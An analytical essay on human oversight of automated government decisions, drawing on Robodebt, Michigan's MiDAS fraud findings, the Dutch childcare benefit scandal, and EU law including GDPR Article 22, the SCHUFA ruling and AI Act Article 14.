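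People could contest a Robodebt debt by proving what they had earned each fortnight, but the scheme went back as far as 2010–11, and they might no longer have their payslips. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, point out that this reversed the burden of proof and left many people with no practical way to contest a debt. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of the people the department tried to contact did not respond, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

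The court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) gives a wider count of 794,000 debts and 526,000 people, and puts the cost at A$2.4 billion, including a further settlement of A$548.5 million that a judge approved in June 2026. *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (AAP, 2026) reports that the judge thanked two women whose sons had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

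#### How much automation contributed

A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in 2023. It found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase, which began in July 2016 (quoted in Murray and colleagues). According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the commission considered the removal of people a key factor in the harm.

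But the averaging predated the online system. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, a manual programme begun in July 2015 had already dramatically increased the use of averaging. In early 2016 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, warned colleagues and managers that the process did not collect the information needed to calculate a debt properly. After heavy public criticism in early 2017, the minister added a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging, but the government kept raising debts from averages alone until November 2019.

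Automation therefore explains the scale of the harm better than the error itself. Software could send far more notices than staff could, and it removed people like Taylor who might have seen that something was wrong. But putting a person back in the process achieved little while that person had to apply the same rule. According to the EDPS, employees were formally responsible for checking the notices but passed many without proper review because managers set volume targets. Better checking would have helped only if employees had been free to reject an average as evidence.

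Staff sometimes could not even stop the system from contacting someone. In a report excerpted in *Robodebt* (2022), the Australian Senate's Community Affairs Committee describes a woman with a brain injury who kept receiving calls about a debt that was under review. The agency told her advocate that a computer was making the calls and that staff could not override it.

#### What the department's own figures could show

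The department defended the scheme on the grounds that about 80% of the initial letters it sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt once it finished the review. The true error rate could have been much higher than the 20% critics cited, because the 80% included debts calculated by averaging, the same method whose accuracy was in question.

It was also hard to establish what the officials knew. In 2021 the judge in the class action saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The government had refused the Senate committee's repeated requests for legal advice and internal briefings. The royal commission, which could compel people to produce documents, found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

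The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies tell people when they automate decisions, explain the process in plain language and publish the rules for experts to examine. It also proposed a body to audit automated decisions. Publishing the rules would probably have exposed the flaw in Robodebt's income averaging quickly, since anyone who has done casual work could have seen it.

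### Fraud findings in Michigan

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud and impose penalties. The system decided some cases alone and referred others to an investigator. The agency later reviewed the fraud findings that people had not appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the results.

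| Who made the original fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, followed by an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The Associated Press (2017) reported an earlier figure, a 93% reversal rate for the computer's decisions, from the first batch of the review. Michigan Building Trades gives the counts as 20,965 reversals in 22,427 cases.

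Some people still owed money after the agency reversed its finding of fraud against them. According to the agency, most people whose findings it reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. They had still been wrongly penalised for fraud. The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

#### Why the two rates are hard to compare

Investigators may well have prevented many false findings, as the gap of 41 percentage points suggests, but the agency did not choose at random which cases they would see, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

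Suppose there are two kinds of case. In clear cases, 20% of fraud findings are wrong, and in doubtful ones 90% are wrong, whether or not an investigator takes part. If 93% of the computer's cases are doubtful but only 34% of the investigators' are, the reversal rates will be about 85% and 44%, as in Michigan, even though the investigators made no difference. If the system instead referred the most confusing cases to staff, the table understates how much investigators helped.

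According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the cases that involved staff also included contact with the claimant. A claimant who can explain a gap in the records may avoid a false finding even if the official who hears the explanation adds no judgement.

The table also omits the cases in which investigators may have done the most good. The review covered only people who had received a fraud penalty, so the table leaves out flagged cases that an investigator looked at and dropped. It also leaves out the 4,955 cases that people had resolved through appeals. To measure the investigators' effect, the agency would have had to send them a random share of flagged cases and follow every case, including those that ended without a penalty.

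#### An error that the investigators shared

A reversal rate of 44% is very high for accusations of fraud, whatever the investigators prevented. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had by then reviewed 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them. It made 72% of those reversals because the original finding rested on wages averaged over a quarter of a year.

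This is almost the same mistake as Robodebt's. With averaging, a man who works for the first six weeks of a quarter and claims benefits for the other seven appears to have worked throughout. Taken together, the percentages imply that averaging led to a reversed finding in about a third of the cases reviewed by then, even though staff had taken part in all of them. Some of these people may really have worked while claiming, because the agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which were often hard to get. Even so, the agency had accused them of fraud without the evidence to show it.

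### Dutch officials between the score and the family

In the Netherlands, a person did decide each case. From 2013, the tax authority used an algorithm to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Non-Dutch nationality raised the score. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials were not told why an application had scored highly.

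The harm to parents depended on the law as much as on the algorithm. The authority read the rules as all or nothing, so a parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs could have to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019. In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The algorithm was only one source of harm, because fraud teams also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency.

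Officials who treat every file alike cannot correct bias in how the files were selected. Suppose 1,000 Dutch families and 1,000 families of other nationalities apply, and half of the applications in each group contain a small mistake. The score sends 20 files from the first group and 100 from the second to officials, who find every mistake. Ten Dutch families and 50 others then lose their benefit. An audit of the officials' decisions would find no discrimination, since they rejected half of the files they received from each group, but they never saw the files of the other 490 Dutch families who had made the same mistakes.

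Human involvement thus did little to protect the families, partly because the officials could not see how the score had selected each family and partly because the rule they applied was so harsh. Carney notes that tribunals, courts and public consultation have all failed to stop similar welfare systems in other countries.

### What an override count can show

Agencies often cite overrides as evidence that people remain in charge, which critics dispute because overrides are rare. Spain's VioGén system rates the danger to women who have reported violence by a partner or former partner, and police use the rating to decide how much protection to give. Spanish officials told the *New York Times* in 2024 that officers accepted the rating about 95% of the time.

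Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined the help they could receive. Advisers could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil-liberties organisation, reported that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases.

Neither figure alone shows whether the officials were checking. The next table compares two invented offices that each decide 1,000 cases with a tool and override it in 2% of them.

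| | Office A: excellent advice | Office B: rubber-stamping |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the tool gets wrong | 20 | 200 |
| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Overrides that correct an error | 18 | 18 |
| Overrides that introduce an error | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong decisions in the end | 4 | 184 |

The officials in office A catch 90% of the tool's errors, and those in office B catch 9%. An auditor who examined every override would find no difference, because 18 of the 20 overrides in each office are right. The difference is in the 980 cases in each office where officials accepted the output, of which 2 are wrong in office A and 182 are wrong in office B.

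An agency could therefore learn more by having other officials decide a random sample of accepted cases again without seeing the tool's output. In a sample of 100, they should find about 19 errors in office B and probably none in office A. This method works for benefit calculations, which have a right answer, but less well for VioGén. If a woman with a high rating comes to no harm, the rating may have been wrong or the protection may have worked.

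Frequent overrides are not a sign of good oversight. Bail judges in one mid-Atlantic city overrode more than half of their tool's recommendations to detain, and most of the judges did worse than the tool.

#### What limits the number of overrides

The 95% figure also depends on which changes the rules allow. Spanish officers could raise VioGén's rating but not lower it, so the count of overrides leaves out every case in which an officer thought the rating was too high. This rule may be sensible, since underestimating the danger can lead to a death, but it means the figure cannot be compared with those from systems that allow changes in both directions.

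In Poland, the EDPS found that advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to depart from the result. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The output also gave advisers little help in judging whether it suited the individual. These details are better evidence of rubber-stamping than the rate, because they explain why an adviser who doubted a result might still have accepted it.

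### The legal line between deciding and advising

European law treats algorithms that decide differently from algorithms that advise, so a court may have to determine which role a system plays. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or that the person has explicitly agreed to.

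Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an agency could try to avoid it by hiring someone to click "approve" on every decision. European data protection authorities rejected this in guidelines adopted in 2018, which require meaningful involvement by a person with the authority and competence to change the decision. Poland's advisers had the authority on paper, but it is doubtful that they would have met this standard where managers prohibited overrides.

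#### The SCHUFA ruling

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells banks scores estimating how likely a person is to repay a debt. After a bank rejected her loan application, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA refused to give her the details and argued that the bank had made the decision.

The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, applicants would be left without protection, because the bank could say that its employee had decided and that it did not know how the score worked, while SCHUFA, which did know, could say that it had decided nothing. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led the bank to refuse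 a consumer loan.

The ruling makes the legal role of a score depend partly on how people use it. This is sensible, but as in Dane County, decisions that usually match the scores are only weak evidence that people relied on them. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a poor score might have refused most of them anyway, because it can also see their income and debts. A bank could test this by hiding the score from its staff for a random sample of applicants, although courts have not required it.

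It is also less clear how the ruling applies to a score that only selects people for an inspection, as in the Dutch scandal. The inspection may lead to nothing, and if it leads to a demand for money, an official has looked at the file first. The EDPS, which stresses that it is not interpreting the law, suggests that if officials rely heavily on a tool's recommendations, the agency should presume the process is automated and put effective oversight in place.

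#### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made without people, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

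Making people aware of bias is probably the weakest of these protections. In the flight-simulator research, training about automation bias helped only partly, and a warning about discrimination made little difference to the hiring and lending professionals.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, identify three benefits people hope to gain from oversight: fewer biased or mistaken outcomes, someone who can answer for the decision, and empathy for a person's circumstances. They conclude that the Act only partly supports these aims. Among other gaps, it gives too little detail on how organisations should arrange oversight and how long it should last, and its explanation requirements could increase over-reliance.

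These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and the courts. For AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate, such as lifts, it postponed them until 2 August 2028. Most of the tools in this field fall under the earlier date.

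The Act would probably not have covered Robodebt, because its definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, such as dividing a yearly income by 26. Article 22 covers any automated processing of personal data, and Robodebt's online phase would clearly have counted as automated decision-making under it. The manual step added in 2017 would have made this less certain, though it would not have made the debts more accurate.

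### Whether oversight rules protect flawed tools

Ben Green, who ran the experiments on risk scores with Yiling Chen, argues that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong, but that the promise of oversight makes a faulty tool seem safe enough to use. He also argued that when the tool fails, the blame can fall on a front-line official with little control over it instead of on the agency that bought it or the company that built it.

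Robodebt offers some support for the claim about legitimacy. The royal commission accepted that the minister who added the manual step in 2017 partly wanted to improve the system, but found that he was also trying to repair the scheme's image and avoid open scrutiny of its fundamental features. The averaging continued for more than two years afterwards. The EDPS is also concerned that an organisation may test a tool less thoroughly if it expects people to catch the errors. It cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe cancer treatments that doctors often lacked the time or information to challenge.

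The general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is harder to defend. Hotline workers in Allegheny County noticed many scores that were too low, and the Michigan figures are consistent with investigators having prevented thousands of false findings. How well people oversee an algorithm depends largely on what information they can see and what actions they can take.

The usual reply to Green is that agencies can design oversight well. The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues: officials need a way to intervene, the information to judge the output, the freedom to depart from it, and intentions that fit the role. Australian staff who could not stop an automated call lacked the first. Dutch officials who did not know why a family had a high score lacked the second, and Polish advisers whose managers prohibited overrides lacked the third. The EDPS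 cites Robodebt's volume targets as an example of how an agency can undermine the fourth.

An agency can also test whether its oversight works, which a list of conditions does not show. It can insert cases with known errors into a training exercise and count how many the officials catch, or have others decide a sample of accepted cases again. Green would accept such evidence. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show that its form of oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it.

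The remaining disagreement is about what should happen when nobody has done the tests. Under Green's proposal, the agency could not use the tool. Article 14 requires a design that allows effective oversight but does not explicitly require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. Green's rule would be slower and sometimes delay a useful tool, but that seems acceptable for decisions such as accusing people of fraud.

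Even a test can mislead if the agency decides which answers are correct. If Australia's department had tested its staff by comparing their answers with debts it had calculated by averaging, an employee who approved every notice would have received a perfect score, and Colleen Taylor might have failed.
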